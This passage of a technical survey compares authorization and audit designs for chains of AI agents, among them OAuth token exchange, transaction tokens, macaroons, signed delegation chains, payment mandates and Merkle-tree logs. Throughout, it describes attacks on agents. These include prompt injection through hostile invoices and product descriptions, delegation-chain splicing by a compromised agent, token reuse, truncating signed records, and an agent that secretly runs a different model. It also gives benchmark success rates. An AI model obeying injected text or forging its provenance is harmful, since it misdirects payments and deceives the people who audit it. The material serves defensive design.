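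Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, because B keeps its own identity while acting for the employee. The alternative is impersonation, in which B sends no actor token and the new token identifies only the employee. The payment service then cannot detect that an agent is involved.

The new token can carry fewer permissions than the old one, but the standard does not require this, so attenuation depends on the authorization server's policy. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the tokens, so if the employee withdraws A's token, B's may stay valid until it expires. A short lifetime limits the damage, and the token in the standard's main example lasts one minute.

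### What a service may do with the earlier names

The standard restricts how the payment service can use the nested claims as call provenance. A service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service may therefore refuse a request because of the employee or B, but it may not use A's entry to enforce a rule such as "pay only if an approved orchestrator started the task".

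The restriction makes sense because A does not sign its own entry. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft that proposes stronger evidence, notes that the reader must trust the latest issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully.

Even an honest issuer might sign a false delegation chain. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) describes how a compromised agent could combine tokens from unrelated tasks. Suppose an attacker controls agent A, which holds one employee's token, and obtains a credential for agent C, which normally works only for another employee. A presents the first employee's token as the subject token and C's credential as the actor token. Both are genuine, and the standard does not require the server to check that they belong together. The server may then issue a token that names C as acting for the first employee, although nobody delegated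 that task to C.

Chhaya derived the attack from the standard's text with the help of AI models and did not demonstrate it on a product. A careful server could refuse the exchange. The standard's optional "may_act" claim lists who may act for the user, but it does not help if the attacker has compromised an agent on the list. Ignoring earlier actors is not a complete defence either, because the false token names C as the current actor, which the standard lets services consider. The false history would also end up in audit logs.

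Two further drafts are meant to make the chain more consistent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to describe actors in different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six sets of rules for extending, disclosing and checking the chain.

### Transaction tokens

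The example token allows B to pay invoices but does not specify the supplier or the €400. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that can carry such details through a trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules, such as a company's internal network.

When a request enters the domain, the first program exchanges the access token for a transaction token at a separate service. That service signs the facts that should stay the same until the work is finished, and each program passes the token on unchanged. In the draft's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The signed facts include the action, the stock and the quantity, as well as the customer's country and status, which the service adds itself.

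A transaction token for the invoice could fix the supplier, the account number and the amount. If B ordered €4,000, the payment service could compare the order with the token and refuse the order. B lacks the signing key, so it could not do what the hospital did. It could ask for a replacement token, but the issuing service must not widen the permitted actions or change the user. B could also request an entirely new token with a higher amount. The draft leaves this to local policy, which might let the program at the entrance set an amount but not programs further down the chain.

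A transaction token should last minutes at most, because an attacker who copies it can reuse it until it expires. Recipients can prevent reuse by recording transaction identifiers, as the insurance agent did with its nonces. The token does not authenticate the program that presents it, so each hop still needs a pairwise check.

The design works best when the details are known at the start, as in a share order. The employee's request to "pay the invoices" contains no amount or account number. If A gets the token before it opens the inbox, the token cannot include those details. If A waits until it has read the invoices, it may already have taken a false account number from a malicious invoice, and the token would then block any correction.

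*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the design by replacing the token whenever work passes to another agent. Each replacement updates the information about the agents and preserves the user's identity. This gives a better record of who took part but does not solve the problem of details that come from a hostile document.

### Crossing into another company

A transaction token is valid only inside its own trust domain. If the payment service belongs to a bank, the company needs another way to show whom the request is for. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing standards for this purpose:

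1. B asks the company's authorization server for a grant addressed to the bank's authorization server.
2. The company's server checks B's token and signs the grant.
3. B presents the grant to the bank's server, which checks the signature and its own policy.
4. The bank's server issues an access token that B can use at the bank.

The company and the bank have to agree in advance that the bank will accept grants signed with the company's key. The draft recommends that each grant name only one authorization server, so that the bank's server cannot present it to a third company.

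The company's server may add, remove or change claims when it creates the grant. This protects privacy, since the bank does not need to know the names of internal systems. However, the bank must rely on the company's account of the chain because it cannot check the original tokens. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a related draft that starts from a transaction token and removes internal details before the grant leaves the company.

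This work is further along than most of the agent proposals. According to the IETF's record of the draft, Keycloak, Okta and Auth0, which all provide login and access software, had implementations by April 2026.

### Permission for an agent and for a single payment

Kasselman and colleagues apply the existing OAuth standards to agents rather than propose a new protocol. They treat an agent as a workload and give it exactly one identifier. One rule, specific to language models, is that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because prompt injection could cause it to reveal or misuse them. The surrounding software therefore has to attach the token after the model has chosen an action.

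They also require the authorization server to turn the user's approval into a grant that other services can verify, so a confirmation button in the agent's own interface is not enough. A2A's pause for authorization does not define what an approval means, and *Txn Challenge* (2026), another draft, could help define it. As DeCock describes it, the payment service rejects B's first request and returns a signed description of the payment. The authorization server shows this description to the right person and, after approval, issues a token for that payment only. B cannot alter the description, so the person approves the same payment that the service will check.

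An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), extends OAuth and OpenID Connect to cover the whole relationship between a user and an agent. It uses three tokens: the user's ordinary identity token, a token that identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token that links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and under what conditions. A service that receives them can establish who authorized the agent and hold that person to account.

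South and colleagues also suggest translating a user's ordinary-language instructions into structured access rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. Kasselman and colleagues leave this step out of their draft, although every later step depends on it. If the translation of "pay the invoices" allows payments to any account, the server will issue a valid token with too much permission.

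Most of these documents are still Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews them or the IETF publishes them as standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so a draft can exist without the IETF's support.

| Document | Status | Date | Expiry date on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | Proposed Standard | January 2020 | None |
| Crossing domains, Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved; awaiting publication in August 2026 | July 2026 | 20 January 2027 |
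| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group draft | July 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
| Agent authentication, Kasselman and colleagues | Individual draft | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| Approval of single transactions, *Txn Challenge* | Individual draft | June 2026 | 27 December 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains, Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
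| Transaction tokens for agents, Raut | Individual draft | May 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Common actor format, McGuinness | Individual draft | April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

### Eight requirements and no complete standard

*Delegation Without Trust*, the analysis by Dantuluri and Sundi, examines whether the existing standards are enough when an attacker controls what the models write. It considers four threats:

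- An attacker turns an agent into a confused deputy.
- A thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Prompt injection leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- An attacker takes over a subordinate agent that has too much permission.

The analysis derives eight requirements from these threats. The table shows how Dantuluri and Sundi rate five of the nine standards and technologies they compared. SPIFFE is the workload identity standard that Red Hat used to check Agent Cards.

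| Requirement | OAuth 2.1 | Token exchange | DPoP | SPIFFE | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace permission back to a person | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Only narrow permission at each hop | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Bind tokens to their holder | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | No | No | Yes | No |
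| Spread the news of a withdrawn permission | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Make access decisions outside the model | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |

No single standard meets all eight requirements. Tokens that their holders can narrow do better on the first two, but they do not replace keys automatically. None of the nine fully meets the requirements for withdrawal and logging, so a company could adopt all of them and still have gaps there.

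The ratings come from reading specifications, and some are debatable. A second table in the same paper rates MCP differently on key replacement, withdrawal and logging. Of the four frameworks in the analysis, only MCP has any built-in protection, a partial defence against token theft. It remains vulnerable to the other three threats.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a service that stands between agents and tools. At each hop it issues a new short-lived token with narrower permissions, bound to the agent that receives it. It also checks every tool call without using a model. The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

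These results show that the requirements can work together in a program of about 160 lines. The designers chose the attacks themselves and did not connect the broker to the frameworks or to a live model. The broker confines a confused deputy to its task but cannot detect misuse within the task, such as paying a false invoice.

### Trust in the issuer

All these designs depend on the party that issues the tokens. An attacker who obtains its signing key can issue validly signed tokens for any user, chain of agents and amount. SAGA's Provider had less of this power because owners signed their agents' details themselves. Binding tokens to keys does not help against a dishonest issuer, which can bind a false token to the attacker's key. When a request crosses into another company, the receiving company has to trust the sender's issuer as well as its own.

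Each token exchange also requires a request to the authorization server, so a failure there can stop agents from passing work to each other even if the agents and tools are running normally.

An honest and reliable issuer can vouch for the permission, but it usually cannot judge the content of the request. OAuth tokens supply call provenance but not data provenance. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox matters for both, since an agent needs permission to read it and the messages may contain hostile text. A transaction token can preserve the account number exactly as A supplied it, but it cannot show whether A copied it from the company's supplier records or from a stranger's email.

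## Delegation chains that each agent signs and can only narrow

With OAuth token exchange, an agent must go through the authorization server to pass on part of its permission. Capabilities remove that step. A capability is an unforgeable token that carries the permission itself, so a service can decide from the token whether to allow a request. The holder can make a weaker version for another agent but not a stronger one.

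The idea of capabilities dates from 1966, and Hardy recommended them for the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An ordinary token that lets an agent check flight availability may also let it buy the ticket with a company card, whereas a capability could permit only the flight search.

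### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a replacement for web cookies, which are easy to steal and often carry broad permissions. A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further by adding conditions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer.

The method uses HMAC, the message authentication code from the insurance prototype. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a first tag from the macaroon's identifier. Each new caveat *cᵢ* then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

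*t₀* = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*tᵢ* = HMAC(*tᵢ₋₁*, *cᵢ*)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest tag. Suppose a payment service issues a macaroon to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C:

| Who acts | What it adds | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Identifier "account 57" | *t₀* = HMAC(*K*, "account 57") |
| A | "amount ≤ €400" | *t₁* = HMAC(*t₀*, "amount ≤ €400") |
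| A | "payee = Northside Paper" | *t₂* = HMAC(*t₁*, "payee = Northside Paper") |
| B | "expires at 15:00" | *t₃* = HMAC(*t₂*, "expires at 15:00") |

C presents the macaroon with *t₃*. The service holds *K*, so it can recompute all four tags and compare the last one with *t₃*. It then checks the payment against every caveat.

C cannot remove the expiry time, because that requires *t₂*, which it cannot compute from *t₃*. If it changes €400 to €4,000, the tags no longer match. It can add "amount ≤ €4,000", but this has no effect because the service still enforces the €400 limit.

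Unlike the hospital in the insurance prototype, the holder of a macaroon never receives *K*, the key that protects the limits. But a caveat binds only the agents that come after the one that added it. A still has *t₀*, so an attacker who takes over A can start a new chain from it without the €400 limit.

Macaroons have two other weaknesses. They are bearer tokens, as the computer science blog Hacking Distributed (2014) points out. Also, a service needs *K* to check a macaroon, so it could forge one too. This is acceptable if the same service issues and checks the macaroon, but not if several companies have to check it.

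### A signature at each hop

Public-key signatures solve the second problem. In Niyikiza's design, each token contains the permissions, an expiry time, the public key of the agent that receives it and, after the first token, a hash of the previous one. The invoice payment would work as follows:

1. The company's issuer signs token *T₀*, which allows A to pay Northside Paper up to €400 before 15:00.
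2. A writes *T₁* for B with the same or narrower permissions and signs it with A's private key.
3. B writes *T₂* for C in the same way.
4. C sends all three tokens to the payment service and signs the request with its own private key.
5. The service checks *T₀* with the issuer's public key, which it already has. It checks each later token with the public key named in the token before it.
6. The service compares the permissions at each hop and rejects the chain if any token permits more than the previous one.

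An attacker who controls B has three ways to try to raise the limit to €4,000. Editing *T₀* breaks the issuer's signature, and creating a new *T₀* requires the issuer's private key. The third way is to write €4,000 into *T₂* and sign it correctly. Signatures alone would not stop this, so the service must also compare the limit in *T₂* with the €400 limit in *T₁*, a check that the insurance prototype lacked.

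C also cannot discard *T₂* and use *T₁*, which may be broader, because *T₁* names B's public key and C would need B's private key to sign the request.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, also requires permissions to stay the same or narrow at each step. But under the proposal, services check a step's signature only if it has one. Without signatures, a service has to trust whoever compiled the chain, as it does with OAuth's actor claims.

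These formats are still new. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carried a verifiable delegation chain. Niyikiza, who works for the company Tenuo, submitted the design to the IETF as an individual draft in March 2026, set to expire in September.

### Four designs for agents

Four recent designs record or restrict delegation in different ways. AIP and HDP put the chain in a token that travels with the task. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) has a central identity provider issue a new token for each agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga) puts a gateway between the agents and their tools, and the gateway narrows the permissions itself.

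| Design | What a hop adds | Who signs | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | Recipient, permitted tools, budget and purpose | The agent that delegates | The service that receives the request | Rejected all 600 scripted attack attempts |
| HDP | Agent, time and a summary of the action | The issuer | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | States processing times but describes no experiment |
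| Agentic JWT | Agent's name and workflow step | The identity provider | The identity provider, then the service | Reports that it blocked every threat, without detailed results |
| Bounded Agents | Narrower permissions and any new prohibitions | The gateway's infrastructure | The gateway, before each tool call | 3,154 test instances, with mixed results by type of attack |

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit, an existing format for tokens made of signed blocks. The first block sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block, and the last agent can add a report of the result.

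In one example from *AIP*, an orchestrator has access to every tool and a budget of $5. It gives a research agent access to two tools and a budget of 50 cents. That agent gives a temporary helper one tool and 10 cents, and the helper reports that it spent 3 cents. The helper signs this report itself, so the signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. Another party can check the result and sign it too, but the protocol does not require this.

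The 600 attack attempts were six attacks, each repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six, including forgery and the use of an expired token. They missed the other two because they do not limit the number of delegations or require each agent to give a reason for delegating. Requiring a reason is a weak check, since AIP rejects an empty reason but accepts a false one.

A chain with five delegations took less than a millisecond to check and was under 2.5 kilobytes. These measurements come from one computer, and nobody had yet tested AIP in a production system.

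The Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol records who authorized a task and which agents handled it. The issuer signs the user's identity and the scope of the permission. Every later signature covers the new entry and everything before it, so a change in the middle of the record invalidates the signatures that follow.

Removing the most recent entries from a record does not break any signature, because the shorter record was valid before the agents added those entries. A compromised agent could therefore hide the latest hops by passing on an older copy. Muruaga describes the same weakness in linked logs and recommends regularly publishing the latest hash elsewhere.

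*HDP* emphasizes that anyone can verify the record offline. But the first version signs every entry with the issuer's key, so to add an entry, an agent must either contact the issuer or hold the key itself. An agent that holds the key could rewrite the whole record. The planned second version gives each agent its own key.

Even a complete record can be misleading. If prompt injection causes a genuine agent to describe its action falsely, the protocol will preserve the false description.

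Goswami's Agentic JWT is closer to OAuth than to a macaroon, because agents cannot narrow their tokens themselves. Developers register each agent with the identity provider, along with a checksum of its instructions, tools and settings. When the agent needs a token, software running beside it recomputes the checksum. The identity provider compares the result with the registered checksum and can also check that the agent is at an approved step in a registered workflow.

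The checksum can detect when someone replaces an agent's instructions. It is less useful against prompt injection, because an agent's input normally changes as it reads new documents. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from injected text and that the method needs testing in a range of real situations.

The token lists the agents in the delegation chain, but they do not sign their own entries. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a later IETF draft, recommends but does not require that the identity provider check this list. The workflow check depends on a list of completed steps that the client's software supplies. An attacker who controls that software can report an approval that never happened.

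Goswami tested the design on four agents that find and fix vulnerable software packages. In the 2025 paper, Goswami says the design blocked all the threats but leaves the full results to a later publication. Goswami also has a pending patent application on the system.

**Bounded Agents.** In Muruaga's design, the agents do not sign or narrow anything. A gateway holds a signed description of the session's permissions and checks every tool call against it. A scope has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and prohibited combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the limits on the second agent's role:

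(*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*, *D₁* ∩ *D₂*, *X₁* ∪ *X₂*)

The new scope keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it keeps all the prohibitions from either one. Authority can therefore never expand along the chain. This guarantee depends on the gateway, since an attacker who controls it can ignore the scope.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed permissions, called mandates, for purchases by AI agents. An intent mandate records what the user wants and the conditions for buying it, such as a maximum price, so an agent can buy it later when the user is away. A cart mandate records the exact items and price. A payment mandate indicates to the payment network and the bank that an agent was involved.

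Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes, reviews a cart with one pair for €90, and signs it. If the agent then changes the price to €190, the signature no longer matches. A signed cart protects the purchase better than a general permission to use the user's card.

The signature does not protect what the agent does before the user signs. A seller could hide text in a product description that leads the agent to recommend the seller's shoes over better ones. The user might then sign an accurate cart without knowing why the agent chose it. If the user is away and has signed an intent mandate for any running shoes under €120, the agent could buy the seller's shoes without violating the mandate. A mandate also does not stop the agent from revealing the user's address or other private information to a seller.

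### Harm within the permitted scope

Muruaga's tests give some idea of how much damage an agent can do without exceeding its permissions. InjecAgent, a public set of prompt injection tests, has 544 cases in which an attacker tries to steal data and 510 in which the attacker tries to cause harm directly. The gateway blocked all the data theft, but 60.4% of the direct attacks succeeded. Most consisted of a single permitted action, such as a payment from an agent that is allowed to make payments. Stopping them would require checking the details of the action, such as who receives the money.

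The results were better for data theft, which usually combines two actions, reading private data and sending it out. The gateway records which actions have already taken place, so it can block the second one.

This works only if someone has identified the dangerous combination in advance. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of prohibited combinations, 39.9% of the data theft attempts succeeded. An attacker can also add steps, for example by copying confidential data into an ordinary document and sending that document to a colleague. Muruaga's implementation can prohibit longer sequences, but it keeps a separate history for each session, so an attack that read the data in one session and sent it in another succeeded.

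In another experiment, Muruaga assumed the attacker already controlled the model. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark, software inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
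| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the harmful action belonged to the same category as the user's task. For example, a task that involved writing to a calendar also let the attacker create an event.

With the gateway, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task less often. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, their completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. Muruaga designed the system and wrote its rules for these benchmarks, so it may perform worse in a new environment.

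Spending limits raise a similar problem. A budget in AIP caps what a token permits, but the protocol does not add up payments, so an agent with a €400 limit could make several payments of €400 unless other software kept track. The agent could also give two helpers tokens for €400 each, and both chains would pass the attenuation check. Muruaga's gateway keeps a running total for the session, but this requires a shared record, so a service that checks a token entirely offline cannot enforce a cumulative limit.

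Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization: limits on accumulated actions, and enforcement when an agent calls a tool.

### Stolen and withdrawn permissions

An attacker who copies a macaroon can use it until it expires. AIP recommends tokens that last less than an hour, but according to its threat model, the token alone does not prevent reuse during that time. HDP ties a token to one session, which prevents reuse in other sessions but not within that one. The token lasts 24 hours by default, although *HDP* recommends minutes for sensitive applications.

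Niyikiza's tokens offer better protection because the holder must sign each request with its private key. Goswami's design also gives each agent a key. Neither design helps if an attacker controls the agent and can use its key, and OAuth's key-bound tokens have the same limitation.

Withdrawing a permission is harder when services check tokens offline. Suppose the employee cancels the invoice task at 14:10, after C has received a chain that expires at 15:00. Every signature remains valid, so the payment service would still accept the chain for a payment at 14:30 unless it had been notified of the cancellation.

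A signed chain makes withdrawal easier than OAuth token exchange does, because token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. With a signed chain, the payment service can see *T₀* and *T₁* as well as C's token. If the issuer publishes a notice withdrawing *T₀*, the service can reject every token derived from it, without a separate notice for each agent. OIDC-A gives each delegation step an identifier, which could support this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that a delegation token state either an expiry time or an address where services can check for withdrawal.

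If the service checks a server for those notices before every action, an outage can stop all the agents. If it downloads a list once an hour instead, a cancelled payment could still go through in the meantime. AIP lets agents publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but its reference software does not enforce the list. A company could reasonably rely on short expiry times for web searches and require a live check for payments.

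### Scopes in ordinary language

All these systems require the service to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Software can compare numbers and lists but has trouble with instructions in ordinary language. For example, an employee might tell an agent to "pay the supplier invoices" without meaning to cover a disputed charge, but "settle the account with Northside Paper" might include that charge.

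HDP stores the user's intention as free text and leaves other software to interpret it. *SentinelAgent* (2026) combines text with a set of permitted actions and an intent vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Software can compare the sets of actions exactly. Comparing vectors can show that two instructions have similar meanings, but not that one permits no more than the other. "Pay the invoice" and "pay the invoice and any late fees" are similar, but the second allows a larger payment.

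Niyikiza avoids this problem by restricting the inputs to each tool. A token can set a maximum number or require a file path to match a pattern. If a token restricts any of a tool's inputs, the service must reject inputs the token does not mention. For example, a token might limit the amount to 400 and specify the payee but omit the currency. The service would then reject a request that specified a currency, so an agent could not turn €400 into 400 units of a more valuable currency. Agents could choose the currency only if the issuer added a rule for it.

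Someone still has to turn "pay the supplier invoices" into exact fields. As with transaction tokens, if A reads a false invoice before the token is created, the attacker's account number could end up in the token, and no later agent could correct it.

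## Signed records of every step in a workflow

A delegation chain shows what each agent had permission to do, but not what it did. When the payment service receives an order for €400, a valid chain does not show whether anyone first compared the invoice with a purchase order. Designers can fill this gap by having every agent sign a record of each step and storing the records in a log that nobody can change unnoticed.

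### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. The invoice task might produce three records:

- *E₁*: "A read invoice 57"
- *E₂*: "The purchasing agent matched invoice 57 to an order", plus the hash of *E₁*
- *E₃*: "B paid €400", plus the hash of *E₂*

If someone edits *E₁*, its hash no longer matches the one stored in *E₂*. Updating *E₂* to match changes the hash of *E₂*, which then no longer matches the one stored in *E₃*. If each agent also signs its own record, an attacker needs all three agents' private keys to hide the edit.

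An unsigned chain gives much weaker protection. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on genetic sequences, acknowledges that anyone who controls the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. They can also delete the latest records, as an agent can with an HDP record. The operator can make such changes detectable by giving the latest hash and record count to someone outside the organization.

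A secret key also makes the log harder to rewrite. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a keyed hash chain against five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions from the middle and forged hashes. The software detected all 500 attempts, but none of them involved removing the end of the log or preventing an event from being recorded.

### Merkle trees

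Checking one old record in a hash chain means working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The log hashes each record to produce a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root:

leaf = H(0 ‖ record)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means joining data together. The 0 and 1 are marker bytes that stop an attacker from passing off an inner node as a record.

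Suppose the log holds four records with leaves *L₁* to *L₄*, and the payment service needs to check that the log contains *E₃*. The log sends an inclusion proof, which consists of *L₄* and the node above *L₁* and *L₂*. The payment service computes *L₃* from *E₃*, combines it with *L₄*, combines the result with the node it received, and compares the final value with the root. For a log of a million records, an inclusion proof needs only about 20 hashes.

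The log regularly signs its current root, together with the number of records and the time. It can also supply a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log begins with all the records of an older version. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same methods.

### A security review with five agents and six approvals

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) adds a log of this kind to A2A. Each agent's card contains an identifier derived from its public key, and the agent signs every event it adds to the log.

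Their example is FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. Agents prepare the evidence, and people make the decisions.

| Event | Who signs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *E₀* | Authorizing official | Approves the boundary of the system under review |
| *E₁* | Coordinator agent | Starts the work |
| *E₂* | Evidence agent | Collects an inventory of the system |
| *E₂ₐ* | Compliance officer | Confirms that the inventory matches the boundary |
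| *E₃* | Scanning agent | Scans the system for vulnerabilities |
| *E₃ₐ* | Security officer | Accepts the remaining risks |
| *E₄* | Packaging agent | Assembles the security plan |
| *E₄ₐ* | Compliance officer | Approves the plan |
| *E₅* | Liaison agent | Sends the evidence to an outside assessor |
| *E₅ₐ* | Outside assessor | Signs an assessment report |
| *E₆* | Government officials | Decide whether the service may operate |

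Every event after *E₀* points to its predecessor, and *E₃* contains a hash of the scan report. The security officer's approval therefore applies only to that report. If someone later replaces the report with a different one, the hash will not match.

An assessor who wants to verify the chain starts from the latest event:

1. The assessor checks the signature on the event. The public key comes from the Agent Card or, for a person, from an identity registry.
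2. The assessor asks a Proof Server for the event's inclusion proofs and the signed roots. This server has already checked them against the logs.
3. The assessor checks the Proof Server's signature on the package.
4. The assessor follows the pointer to the previous event and repeats the process until *E₀*.

An agent can make similar checks before it accepts a request. If a proof is missing or a signature is wrong, the agent ends the interaction. The log can therefore be used to stop work as well as to explain it later.

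The assessor has to trust the Proof Server unless they also recompute the inclusion proofs, which the design leaves optional. A more serious gap is that none of the four steps requires any particular approval. If the scanning agent pointed *E₃* directly at *E₂*, every signature, proof and pointer would still be valid, even though no compliance officer had confirmed the inventory. The assessor would need a separate list of required steps to detect the missing approval.

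Malkapuram and colleagues also claim that agents cannot fabricate evidence without detection, but the log would preserve a false inventory if the evidence agent had signed it. They report no experiments. Their worked example computes each root as a simple hash chain, so it does not show the Merkle proofs in use.

Hashes also cannot show that the security plan in *E₄* accurately reflects the inventory and the scans, so the compliance officer has to judge that. Li, Chen and Li (2026), in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, used a language model for a comparable check. Agents signed records of past runs, and a shared service turned these records into reusable workflows, which the signatures did not protect. When attackers altered the workflows, the model compared them with the signed records and detected about 80% of the altered versions.

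### Making one step depend on another

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, turn the list of required steps into rules that software enforces before each action. Every agent and tool has its own key. A caller signs each request together with the identifier of the policy that governs it:

invocation = (arguments, policy, Sign(*K*, arguments ‖ policy))

A tool gate checks the signature and the policy identifier, then decides whether the policy permits the request. An attacker who changes the amount or substitutes a weaker policy invalidates the signature.

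Administrators write the policies in a language called MAPL. A policy has three parts: allowed resources *R*, denied resources *D*, and constraints *C*, such as spending limits. When several policies apply, the gate combines them by intersection:

(*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *D₁* ∪ *D₂*, the strictest of *C₁* and *C₂*)

Suppose the company allows payments up to €1,000 and forbids access to password files, while the finance department sets a limit of €400. Agent B may then pay at most €400 and cannot read password files. Adding another policy can only reduce B's permissions, as in Muruaga's gateway. But the gate treats a missing policy as no restriction. If an error removed the finance department's policy, B's limit would rise to €1,000.

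**Attestations.** A tool that finishes a step signs a statement to that effect, called an attestation, and a policy can require this statement before another step. For example, a hospital could allow an agent to export patient data only if an anonymization tool has attested that it finished. The paper also gives a chain of three policies:

1. The analysis tool requires a logged-in user and produces the attestation "analysis_done".
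2. The report tool requires "analysis_done" and produces "report_done".
3. The email tool requires "report_done".

If a document contained a hostile instruction to send an email immediately, the email tool would reject the agent's request, because the agent has no "report_done" attestation and lacks the key to create one. This improves on Goswami's workflow check, which depends on a list of completed steps that the client's own software supplies.

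An attestation covers only what it records. These example policies specify the completed step but not the file, so a hospital that wrote its policy the same way might let an agent anonymize one file and export another in the same session.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases (100% recall), with no false positives. The cases cover 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across different frameworks and settings. The cryptographic checks and policy evaluation normally took less than a millisecond. Optional checks by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds, and the claim of no false positives does not cover these checks.

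The results depend on three assumptions:

- The central services that store keys, policies and logs are trustworthy. An attacker who controlled them could register a new key or replace a policy.
- Nobody can bypass the gate. By default it runs inside the same process as the agent's software, and the paper excludes attacks that corrupt that process's memory.
- The policies are correct. The system enforces them, but its users have to write them.

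The last assumption explains much of the perfect score. In a re-creation of an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, hidden text contained instructions to steal passwords, and the gate blocked the agent's attempt because the policy already denied access to password files. Like Muruaga's gateway, the gate would still allow a harmful action that the policy permits, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which developed the technology the paper describes.

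### The Chain Verifiability Theorem

A signature shows which agent sent an output, but not how the agent produced it. An agent could advertise one model, secretly run another, and sign the result. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) proposed checking for this by having a verifier rerun the declared model on the recorded input and compare the two outputs. Secure hardware that certifies which program it ran could serve the same purpose.

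The Chain Verifiability Theorem concerns a chain *v₀* → *v₁* → … → *vₙ* that starts with a person or organization *v₀* and continues through agents. Let *vₖ* be the first agent whose computation nobody can verify. Then, according to the theorem, nobody can verify that the output of any later agent *vᵢ* (*i* > *k*) came from a legitimate computation starting at *v₀*, even if a verifier can fully replay *vᵢ* itself.

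The proof is by induction. Suppose verifiers can replay agents A and C but not B, which sits between them. B might have used a different model and turned €400 into €4,000, and its signature and certificate would still be valid. Replaying C shows that C handled an order for €4,000 correctly, but not that B should have sent that order. The next agent receives an output based on the same doubtful amount, so the same argument applies to it.

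The theorem assumes that an attacker can control agents and network traffic, but not people, organizations or certificate authorities, and cannot break the cryptography. Replay also requires the recorded inputs to be genuine, so the sender signs a hash of each message to prevent the recipient from later substituting a different one.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of an unverifiable agent, and it does not imply that the later outputs are wrong. Independent evidence can repair the chain. For example, the payment service could compare B's order with a limit that the employee signed. Zhou recommends human review, secure hardware or a second execution wherever an unverifiable agent must be in the middle of a workflow.

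Replay also offers little protection against prompt injection. If an honest agent copies a false account number from an invoice, the same model will probably copy it again during replay, and the outputs will match.

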